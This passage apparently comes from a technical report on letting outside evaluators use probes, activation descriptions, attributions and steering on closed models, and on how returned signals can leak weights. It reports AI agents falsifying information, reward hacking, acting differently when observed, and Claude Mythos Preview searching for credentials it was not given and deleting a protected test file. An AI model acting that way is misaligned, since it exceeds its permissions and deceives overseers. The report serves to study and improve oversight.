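| Maximum over 10-token windows, with learned weights | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest token score from each of 20 scoring heads, added up | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The mean failed for the same reason as in the invented example. If 100 tokens in a million each score 10 points above the rest, the mean rises by only 0.001. An evaluator who received only the mean score would have learned almost nothing about these attacks, although the token scores contained a usable signal. Relying on the highest individual scores led to false alarms instead, because any one of a million tokens could trigger one.

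The team chose the 10-token window as a compromise. For each position, this probe computes

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ

over the last ten tokens, where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is the weight the probe gives it, and then takes the highest v̄ₜ in the prompt. One odd token usually counts for less than a sustained passage.

The researchers trained this probe only on short prompts, so its performance on long ones is impressive. It did worse on other kinds of attack, missing 26.3% of those that escalated over several turns and 42.5% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. No method was best on every dataset, so an evaluator has good reason to ask for token-level scores, or at least several summaries of them, instead of one number per prompt.

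### How accurate are recent probes?

Probes can be nearly as accurate as language models that read the text, and they cost far less to run. On an overall error measure that weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, the chosen Gemini probe scored 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending Flash the 8% of cases with the least conclusive probe scores reduced the error below that of either method alone, although this result had large uncertainty. An evaluator could similarly use probes to choose which few of many transcripts to examine more closely.

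Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report stronger results for a probe on Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries information forward from earlier tokens. They trained it on more than a million chunks of long agent sessions. With both calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model reading the text.

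Language models did better than the probe on some tests. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while three language models flagged between 0% and 0.09%, although they judged each session as a whole rather than token by token. The language models were also better on short, isolated requests when few false alarms were allowed. The probe had the advantage over these general-purpose models of being trained for this one task.

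The training labels came from a language model that read the text of each session in several steps. The probe learned to reproduce those labels with little compute. Its success shows that probes are efficient, but it is not evidence that activations reveal something the text does not.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested deception probes on recorded sessions in which AI agents worked under pressure and sometimes falsified information. The probe for falsification had a near-perfect AUC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the sessions with falsification. At a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use because they produce too many false alarms. Evaluators should instead ask for the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, especially if the behaviour is rare.

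The agents in these sessions ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the transcripts. The result therefore shows how GLM represents text written by Gemini, not anything about Gemini's internal state, and an outsider could repeat the experiment without Google's help. To test whether access to a closed model's activations is worth having, evaluators could check whether a probe on those activations beats a similar probe on an open-weight model reading the same transcripts.

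Some researchers claim to have found a signal of the model's own state. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model reward hacks (gets a high score by cheating at the task) and describes probes that detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so a test by an outside evaluator would be particularly valuable.

### Whose probe?

The provider can offer a fixed set of probes, or the evaluator can supply its own. Fixed probes are simple to run and may well be more accurate, because providers have data that evaluators lack. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe was still improving when trained on about a million labelled chunks, and that sessions from real use were harder to classify than synthetic ones. Few outside evaluators could assemble such a dataset.

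A fixed probe limits evaluators to the provider's definition of the problem. The Beam probe, for example, learned one company's policy on what counts as cyber misuse. An evaluator who distinguished security testing from crime differently could not adjust the probe. The evaluator also could not rule out that the provider had trained the model in a way that made the probe less sensitive.

An evaluator can't take a probe trained on an open-weight model and use it on another model. The probe's weights w apply only to the activation space of the model it was trained on, and another model may have a different width and will represent the same property along a different direction. The evaluator must either obtain activations to train on or have the interface do the training. In the second case, the evaluator submits labelled prompts, the provider's system trains the probe, and the evaluator receives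 its scores on further prompts whose labels the provider has never seen. The activations stay with the provider, but evaluators could reconstruct them from the scores of enough different probes if they could choose w freely.

I expect the provider's probes and the evaluator's to be most useful together. The evaluator can run both deception probes on the same transcripts and read the ones where they disagree.

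### Text descriptions

The newest signals are written in ordinary language. An interpreter model, usually a specially trained copy of the model under study, receives activations and describes what they represent. The two types that have attracted the most attention are activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and natural language autoencoders, which describe activations without being asked a question.

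Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracles on about a million examples. These included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage from its activations. A question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

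h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added part the same length as h, so the evaluator does not have to adjust it for each layer.

The oracles did better than earlier activation methods on Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models. They identified a hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous activation method, and a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three tasks they equalled or beat the best black-box technique, which makes the case for activations stronger than in the original study. Still, they usually got the hidden word wrong, and because they were not trained to express uncertainty, they often give an answer even when their confidence is low.

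### Do descriptions add anything to the prompt?

An evaluator who wrote the prompt learns nothing from an interpreter that only describes it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpreters offer more than that, using factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. With a Llama model, an interpreter trained to answer questions about activations scored 64% on average, the same as the Llama model scored when given only the prompt and the question. With a Ministral model, the interpreter scored 61%, compared with 68% for the model given only the prompt and the question.

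The interpreter may be recovering the prompt from the activations and then answering from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed that this is feasible. They trained a separate model to reconstruct prompts from activations and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary language model, which matched the interpreter on most of the tasks.

To find out whether the descriptions reflect the target's knowledge or the interpreter's, the researchers then trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented tastes. The interpreter, which had not been trained on these biographies, got every question wrong. When the researchers instead trained only the interpreter on the biographies, its accuracy ranged from 12% to 50%, depending on the question and method, even though the correct answers could not have come from the target. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses,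 because each question had at most ten possible answers. But the pattern suggests that interpreters often report what they learned in their own training.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a related test and got better results. On open-weight models, their oracles correctly answered about 14% of questions about invented people, up from about 5% without training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. The people in this version liked real foods and games, so the oracle at least had words for the answers. Descriptions can therefore convey information that is not in the prompt, but an evaluator cannot assume that any particular description does.

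An oracle's answers are more trustworthy when repeated samples agree. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a hidden word, its answer was correct 46.6% of the time. They then asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and the answer was correct in 94.3% of those.

Some oracles tended to answer "No". On one task, the oracle's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance, but the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. An interface that returned only the word would have lost this signal. For narrow questions, a probe may be the better choice, since oracles given extra training on specific tasks never outperformed simple linear probes.

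### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, found a way to train an interpreter without questions and answers. One model turns an activation h into a text z, and another turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

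where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many texts. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions have led researchers to discoveries they could check by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, so the team searched the training data. They found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers in the original language.

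They also used the method to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not mention. The team sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any token's description referred to a test. This maximum rule risks false alarms because a single token can flag a transcript. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making test scenarios more realistic lowered the measured awareness, as expected if the method works.

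But the descriptions contain many false statements. For example, the description produced from a text about Korean history might name a source the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. The researchers found this by checking claims about the input, but nobody can check claims about the model's beliefs in the same way.

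A high reconstruction score does not prove that a description is true either. The researchers start the training with summaries written by another model. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study of Qwen2.5-7B, replaced these summaries with entirely implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The autoencoder's two models had apparently learned to pass information in a code that only looked like English.

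A simpler option is the Jacobian Lens, which outputs a list of words rather than sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings when the lens was built. The improved lens is still a single linear map for each layer, so it can express much less than an interpreter model can, but it can also add much less that isn't in the activations.

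### How far developers rely on these tools

Developers have become more interested in such tools as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, instead of trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary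 safeguard.

An interpreter that began as a copy of a closed model contains most of that model's weights, so it has to stay with the provider. Outside evaluators would then be relying on the provider's interpreter to describe the provider's model. An interface could help them check its answers by letting them ask each question three times: with the real activations, with activations from an unrelated prompt, and with the prompt text alone. If the answers are the same, they did not come from the activations.

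## What can attributions and interventions tell an evaluator?

Attributions and interventions can help an evaluator find out whether a model used the information in its activations. An attribution estimates how much each part of the prompt, or of the model, contributed to an output. An intervention changes something inside the model during a run, so the evaluator can compare the output with and without the change. Attributions take little enough compute to cover thousands of parts at once, while interventions are slower but provide more direct evidence.

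### Four ways to measure a contribution

An attribution explains a single output number, F. For the prompt "In Fahrenheit, water in Chicago boils at", F could be the logit of "212" minus the logit of "100".

The simplest method is gradient-times-input. The contribution of token i is

Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the token's embedding and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. This estimates how far F would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, on the assumption that the gradient stayed the same all the way.

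Integrated gradients, which dates from 2017, drops that assumption. It starts from a baseline x′, such as embeddings of zero, moves towards the real prompt in small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the prompt and its output on the baseline. With 50 steps, the method takes about 50 times as much compute as a single gradient.

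Activation patching changes the run itself. The software runs a second prompt, copies one of its activations h′ into the first run in place of h, and records the drop in F:

P = F(x) − F(x with h replaced by h′).

Patching each of the example model's 80 layers at each of 500 tokens would take 40,000 runs. A cheaper approximation, attribution patching, estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

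P ≈ (h − h′) · ∂F/∂h.

An invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose "Fahrenheit" supplies evidence of strength a = 2 for the answer "212" and "Chicago" supplies b = 1. The model adds them up, but anything above 2 has no further effect:

F = 3 · min(a + b, 2).

With both clues F is 6, and with neither it is 0.

| Method, with zero as the baseline | "Fahrenheit" | "Chicago" |
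|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 2 |
| Activation patching, one clue at a time | 3 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 |

The two clues together exceed the limit, so a slight change in either has no effect and the gradient is zero. Along the path from the baseline, the gradient is 3 for the first two-thirds and 0 after that. It averages 2, so the contributions are 2 × 2 = 4 for "Fahrenheit" and 1 × 2 = 2 for "Chicago". Patching out "Fahrenheit" leaves only "Chicago" and halves F, but patching out "Chicago" changes nothing because "Fahrenheit" is enough by itself. Patching in "Chicago" when neither clue is present would raise F from 0 to 3.

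All of these numbers are correct, but an evaluator who received only "Chicago: 0" might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the city. The number is hard to interpret without the method, the baseline and the direction of the patch.

### What a summary leaves out

For a 500-token prompt, the example model has 80,000 contributions, one from the attention part and one from the perceptron at every layer and token. An interface would more likely return a summary than the full list, partly because detailed gradients can reveal information about the weights.

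The shortest summary is a list of the k tokens or components with the largest contributions. It leaves out small contributions, which can add up to more than the large ones. If the top ten tokens contribute 1 each and the other 490 contribute 0.1 each, the list omits 49 of the total 59, or 83%. Reporting the total alongside the list would show how much is missing. A list ranked from most positive downwards also omits anything that counted against the output, such as a phrase in the prompt that nearly made the model refuse.

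For fairness testing, even a short list of the most influential features may be enough. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking whether sensitive attributes consistently appear among them, which would point to discrimination.

Totals per layer show how deep in the model the contributions arise, but not which tokens or components they come from. Positive and negative contributions in the same layer also cancel, so a layer with +5 and −5 has the same total as one that contributes nothing. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) still found a difference in layer totals between models that reported faithfully on their own decisions and models that did not. In the faithful models, the totals peaked at layer 38 both when the model decided and when it described the decision. In the unfaithful models, they peaked at layer 49 when the model decided and at layer 38 when it described the decision.

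The same study scored how similar each model's attributions were on the two tasks. Faithful models averaged 0.34 and unfaithful ones 0.08, but the faithful models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26. A faithful model one standard deviation below average would score the same as a typical unfaithful one, so an evaluator could not classify a single model with much confidence.

Models that reason in writing before they answer pose a further problem, because the prompt may affect the answer mostly through the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traced contributions back through the generated text to the prompt. The researchers then deleted prompt sentences, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the output became less likely. Tracing through the reasoning did better than the usual method in all 40 comparisons,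 by 11% on average.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows intermediate steps inside the model as well as the contributions to its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the best-known version at Anthropic. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the outputs of a model's perceptrons from a small number of active features. The features, the prompt's tokens and the candidate outputs become the nodes of the graph. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

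A(s→t) = aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the strength of the source and wₛₜ is the rate at which the target's input changes with it. This is gradient-times-input applied between features. The researchers hold attention patterns fixed, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. This makes the calculation linear, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input.

In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

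Error nodes hold whatever the transcoder fails to predict. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one ends there. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of 11.5%, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 21.7%. When the 18-layer model ran on the transcoder's predictions alone, its most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. In one example graph, 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes instead of at the prompt.

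Pruning also reduces how much of the input a graph accounts for. Another acronym graph, with 236 nodes, accounted for 87% of the input to its important nodes. The default pruning setting cut it to 55 nodes, which accounted for 70%, and a stricter setting cut it to 27 nodes, which accounted for 58%. These figures come from one prompt. Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and take considerable effort to read.

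The gaps may be largest where a safety evaluator most needs an explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused. Evaluators use many such prompts when they look for jailbreaks.

The graphs also don't explain attention, because they hold the attention patterns fixed. When Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered correctly, but the graph mainly showed that it chose B because a feature for text following "(B)" was active. The graph did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right answer, because that depended on attention. By default, the graphs omit inactive features too, so they can miss cases where a model answers a question because something switched off its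 "can't answer" features.

Developers nevertheless find the graphs useful, and Anthropic tried using them in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Some newer methods produce smaller outputs for an interface to return. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that automatically groups the nodes and labels each group in words. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses only a graph's structure to predict whether an answer is faithful, after finding that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected graphs. An interface could return such a prediction without revealing any features, but the evaluator would have no explanation to check.

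### Interventions as requests

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations:

h′ = h + c·v.

Ablation removes something. To ablate a direction v of length 1, the software subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

Ablation can also mean setting a whole component to zero or to its average. Patching replaces h with an activation from another run. In each case the provider's system makes the change, completes the run and returns only the resulting text or logits. The evaluator never sees h, and does not need to see v if the provider supplies it. *circuit-tracer*, a free Python package on PyPI, already offers attribution and intervention as separate operations, and an interface could do the same.

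Suppose a probe detects when a user is a teenager. If ablating the probe's direction leaves the model's answers unchanged, the model was probably not relying on that direction, although it may hold the same information elsewhere, much as "Fahrenheit" made "Chicago" redundant. If the answers change, and ablating random directions has no such effect, the evaluator has evidence that the direction influences the answers. The probe's accuracy is not evidence of this, because it measures only correlation. A direction that fails as a detector can also still steer behaviour, as Donnelly and colleagues found.

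Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, warns that a successful intervention can still mislead, because changing a feature may flip the output even when the feature isn't the step the model normally uses. The feature may only be correlated with the real path, which is hidden in an error node of the attribution graph.

### Steering in the Mythos Preview assessment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the most detailed example of steering in a safety evaluation. The researchers built three directions by subtracting a model's activations on matched prompts. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that do not, the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third was based on agents that behave differently when observed. During automated audits, the researchers subtracted each direction at about a tenth the size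 of a typical middle-layer activation. Much stronger steering began to produce degenerate text.

The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved somewhat more. Cooperation with users' harmful requests rose most. Scores for deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. The researchers ran these tests on an early version of Mythos Preview, so the effects may differ in size in the final version.

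As a control, they steered with directions from neutral pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These had weaker or no significant effects, so the increase did not come from disturbing the activations alone. But the main directions may also carry some general caution about harmful requests, which the control does not rule out. If they do, removing them would make the model more compliant whether or not it had recognised the test. Steering on prompts that the model already takes for real use would help separate the two explanations.

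Another experiment in the same assessment shows why evaluators should try several strengths. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Moderately amplifying the feature and suppressing it both made this behaviour rarer. With moderate amplification, the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused, whereas with suppression it pursued the task by ordinary means and did not consider the search.

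Anthropic did not follow up every internal signal this way. When the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, text descriptions of its activations suggested concern about a grader, but Anthropic did not test whether this affected the model's behavior. An outside evaluator with access to steering could have run that test.

Steering is simple enough to offer through an interface. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that subtracting the difference in activations on one pair of prompts worked for studying evaluation awareness, while attempts at near-complete reverse engineering had been useless. A provider could meet Apollo Research's demand for equal access to steering by offering a fixed direction with adjustable strength. To check that the direction does what the provider claims, the evaluator would also need random directions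 for comparison, and preferably the ability to build a direction from its own prompts.

### How faithful are attributions?

An attribution is faithful if it reflects how the model produced its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for this. The attribution must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and those interventions must be of a kind that occurred in training. Gradient methods tend to fail the first condition because they measure the effects of tiny changes, while people want to know about large ones. Methods that delete or replace inputs tend to fail the second because a prompt with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data.

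Attribution graphs only partly pass the first test. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and compared the effects on other features with the influence their graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for choosing what to test next. But when they compared the whole pattern of changes in the graph's version of the model with the pattern in the real model, the two matched reasonably well one layer after the intervention and much less well many layers later.

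Different methods often disagree about the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is harmless because methods with different baselines measure different quantities, as in the Fahrenheit example. If two methods share a baseline and everything else that defines the quantity, their disagreement is a sign that at least one has failed.

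More than one explanation can also pass the same faithfulness test. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested three gradient-based methods on neural networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the location with the highest attribution flipped the network's decision about half the time, and the three methods' flip rates differed by no more than 0.02. Yet the methods emphasised different kinds of information. An evaluator who received only one of the three attributions would have had no sign of this disagreement.

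A more basic check is to randomise the model's weights. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods for explaining image classifiers produced nearly the same picture after randomisation, so the picture could not have been explaining what the model had learned. The method in the routing study passed a related test. Altering the top location flipped 47% to 49% of decisions with trained weights, compared with 12% to 27% with random weights. Because the rate was well above zero even with random weights, a flip rate means little without this comparison.

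Tests that delete words can also favour the wrong method. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that in some of these tests, the attribution score sets the probability of keeping each word. A method that gives every word a high score can then look better only because it keeps more of the prompt. The paper rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount. An evaluator working through an interface can apply the same principle by comparing the effect of deleting the ten highest-ranked words with the effect of deleting ten random ones.

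An open-weight model is a poor substitute for a closed one when computing attributions, unless the two are closely related. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from prompts with yes-or-no questions and compared the effects across pairs of models. The effects matched less well than the models' answers did, with a median agreement score of 0.451. The best pair, two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, reached 0.826. But removing sentences requires no access to activations or gradients, so an evaluator can run this test on the closed model itself if the provider's API returns log-probabilities.

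## What do the returned signals give away about the model?

Every measurement an interface returns depends on the model's weights, so someone without the weights can treat each measurement as an equation with the weights as the unknowns. Depending on the signal, these equations range from ones a laptop could solve to ones nobody has solved for a large model.

Each returned number gives one equation, which can determine at most about one weight of the same precision. An exact copy of the example model's 70 billion weights would therefore take at least 140 gigabytes of measurements. A copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, which often works almost as well, would take about 35 gigabytes. A model that behaves similarly but has different weights could take far fewer measurements to build, so this requirement protects the weights better than the model's abilities.

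### Logits

Researchers have extracted weights from commercial language models through only one of the signals discussed here, the logits. With h for the example model's final list of 8,192 numbers and W for the table of weights that turns it into the 128,000 logits z, the last step is

z = Wh.

The model computes each prompt's logits from only 8,192 numbers, so they cannot vary freely. In a toy model with three tokens and a width of 1, W might be the column (1, 2, 3). Every prompt's logits would then be a multiple of that column, such as (2, 4, 6) or (5, 10, 15), and anyone who saw two of these vectors could work out that the width was 1.

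For a real model, place many logit vectors side by side as the columns of a table Z, and the final lists behind them as the columns of H. Then

Z = WH, so rank(Z) ≤ 8,192.

The table's rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a combination of the others. It grows with each new logit vector until it stops at 8,192, which reveals the model's width. Because of rounding, no column is an exact combination of others, so researchers look for a sharp drop in the table's singular values, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction. Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits, because a prompt's log-probabilities are its logits all shifted by the same amount.

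The same table reveals most of W. Any 8,192 independent columns of Z equal WG, where G is an unknown table with 8,192 rows and columns. Logits alone cannot determine G, because a model with WG as its last layer and G⁻¹h as its final list would produce the same logits. Mathematicians call this recovering W up to a linear change of coordinates. In the example model, W has about a billion weights, or 1.5% of the total, and the 67 million numbers in G remain undetermined.

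In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first tried this on six open-weight models. They found the width to within one for five, including a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a width of 8,192. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. They then applied the method to five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

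| Model | Width found | API cost of finding the width | API cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used this option to push other tokens into the top five and read their log-probabilities. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, spending less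 than $1,000.

OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Both still return some log-probabilities. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Gemini and several OpenAI models expose values for the top 20 tokens. Twenty values fill only a tiny part of each column of Z, and the most likely tokens differ from prompt to prompt, so the rank argument does not apply directly.

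The final layer is of limited use to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing it and no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, which are not linear. For most providers, disclosing the model's width is probably more sensitive.

An instrumentation interface could easily reopen this leak by returning full logits at every position. An evaluator could then find the example model's width with 17 prompts of 512 tokens. Logits for a fixed set of 1,000 tokens would not reveal the width, however many prompts the evaluator ran, because a table with 1,000 rows cannot have a rank above 1,000.

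Evaluators could also use this leak to check that the model behind the interface is the one that customers use. The space that a model's logits occupy differs from one model to another and changes when the provider updates the weights, so Finlayson and colleagues propose it as a signature. An evaluator could compare the signatures of the two models. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers keep the leak for this reason, as a feature that builds trust.

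### Activations

Activations can disclose much more than logits because they expose the intermediate steps. Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear maps, each of which multiplies a list of numbers x by a table W to get y = Wx. Suppose an interface returned both x and y for many tokens. Someone could place the inputs side by side in a table X and the outputs in a table Y, so that Y = WX, and then compute

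W = YX⁻¹.

This works once there are as many independent inputs as x has numbers. In the example model, 16 prompts of 512 tokens supply 8,192 inputs, which in principle is enough to determine a square map with 67 million weights. In practice it would take slightly more inputs, because many models put the same marker at the start of every prompt. The activations at that position are identical each time, so 16 prompts would supply at most 8,177 independent inputs.

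With more readings than necessary, the usual formula is least squares:

W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

This formula depends on the readings only through two sums over tokens, YXᵀ and XXᵀ. An interface that returned those sums would disclose the whole map, even if it never returned activations for individual tokens. Returning the covariance of activations at one place in the model is much safer, because it includes XXᵀ but not YXᵀ. Averaging does not always protect the weights, so providers should check which quantities an average combines.

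Real models are harder to reconstruct than the formula suggests, for several reasons. First, consecutive readings from the residual stream, the most natural place to take them, are separated by a whole layer rather than a single linear map. That layer contains attention, a nonlinear function and about 850 million weights. Each token supplies at most 8,192 equations about the weights, so a reconstruction would take at least 104,000 tokens. The equations are also nonlinear, so no formula solves them. An attacker would have to train a substitute layer to reproduce the readings and hope that it ended up close to the original.

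Rounding also makes the weights harder to recover, especially when the inputs are nearly linearly dependent. If a map has two inputs and the only available readings are for x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (1, 0.01), the second column of W is (y₂ − y₁)/0.01, so an error of 0.001 in y₂ becomes an error of 0.1 in the weights. Similar errors can arise in language models, because a common 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits and activations vary much less in some directions than in others. Extra readings average out some of the error, and the rest mostly affects directions that activations rarely take, so an imperfect copy could still behave much like the original on ordinary text.

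Some designers treat full access to activations as equivalent to giving up the weights. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) built a system in which a provider runs a DNA model on encrypted data. At every nonlinear step, the data's owner decrypts the activations, computes the step and encrypts the result. This splits the model into short segments whose inputs and outputs the owner can see. Galanopoulos and colleagues do not claim that the system keeps the model confidential. They say a determined owner could use regression to reconstruct each segment with little effort, though they did not test this.

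### Exact recovery of small networks

Two papers from the second half of 2026 prove how much data it takes to recover a network exactly. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) compares an observer who sees only a network's outputs with one who also sees the activations after every layer. (The "probes" are test inputs, not classifiers.) The first observer can identify a network with q weights from 2q + 1 inputs, provided its functions are smooth in a technical sense. For a plain multilayer perceptron, the second observer needs only one more input than the width of the widest layer. If such a perceptron had 70 billion weights and a maximum width of 8,192, the first observer would need about 140 billion inputs and the second would need 8,193.

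The second result relies on inverting the nonlinear function σ. Each layer computes y = σ(Wx + b), so σ⁻¹(y) = Wx + b, which is linear. The proof requires that σ never take the same value twice. SiLU, which is common in language models, fails this condition, as does ReLU. For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues show that no finite set of outputs can identify every network exactly, because a network could always contain a small bump between the test inputs. However, they prove that a limited number of random inputs is likely to give a close approximation.

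They also prove a result for layers of attention with h heads, each of which attends to earlier tokens separately. If the width is d, d(2h + 1) + 1 suitable inputs are enough to determine a unique solution for an observer who sees the activations after every layer. For a width of 8,192 and 64 heads, that is about 1.06 million short inputs. The theorem does not cover the perceptrons, normalisation and running sum of a real transformer, and it does not guarantee that a computer can find the solution.

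The networks that the researchers actually rebuilt were tiny:

| Network | From activations | From outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with layers of 1, 4, 4 and 1 units (33 weights) | Essentially exact | Much larger errors, even with more inputs |
| ReLU network with two hidden layers of width 4 | Almost exact | Failed |
| Two attention layers of width 4, with two heads each | Exact from 9 inputs | Exact from about 31 inputs |

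Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, study an observer who sees even less: a single output number from a single attention layer. The observer submits one altered token followed by m copies of another token. As m grows, the altered token's effect on the output shrinks according to

R(m) = Σₕ cₕrₕ / (m + rₕ),

where each head h contributes one term. The effect shrinks at a different rate for each head, so the outputs for m = 1 to 2H are enough to separate H heads. Repeating this with other tokens recovers the weights that determine each head's effect on the output, in 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries.

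Kim and Kim confirmed this for layers with a width of up to 128 and 8 heads, the largest of which has 132,096 weights and takes 524,273 queries. But they used outputs with 180 digits. When they rounded the outputs to double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, the method succeeded in 99 of 100 trials for a width of 3 with two heads, in 1 of 100 with four heads and in none with eight. The observer must also be able to submit any list of numbers as a token, whereas someone who writes prompts can use only the 128,000 embeddings in the model's vocabulary.

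### Gradients and interventions

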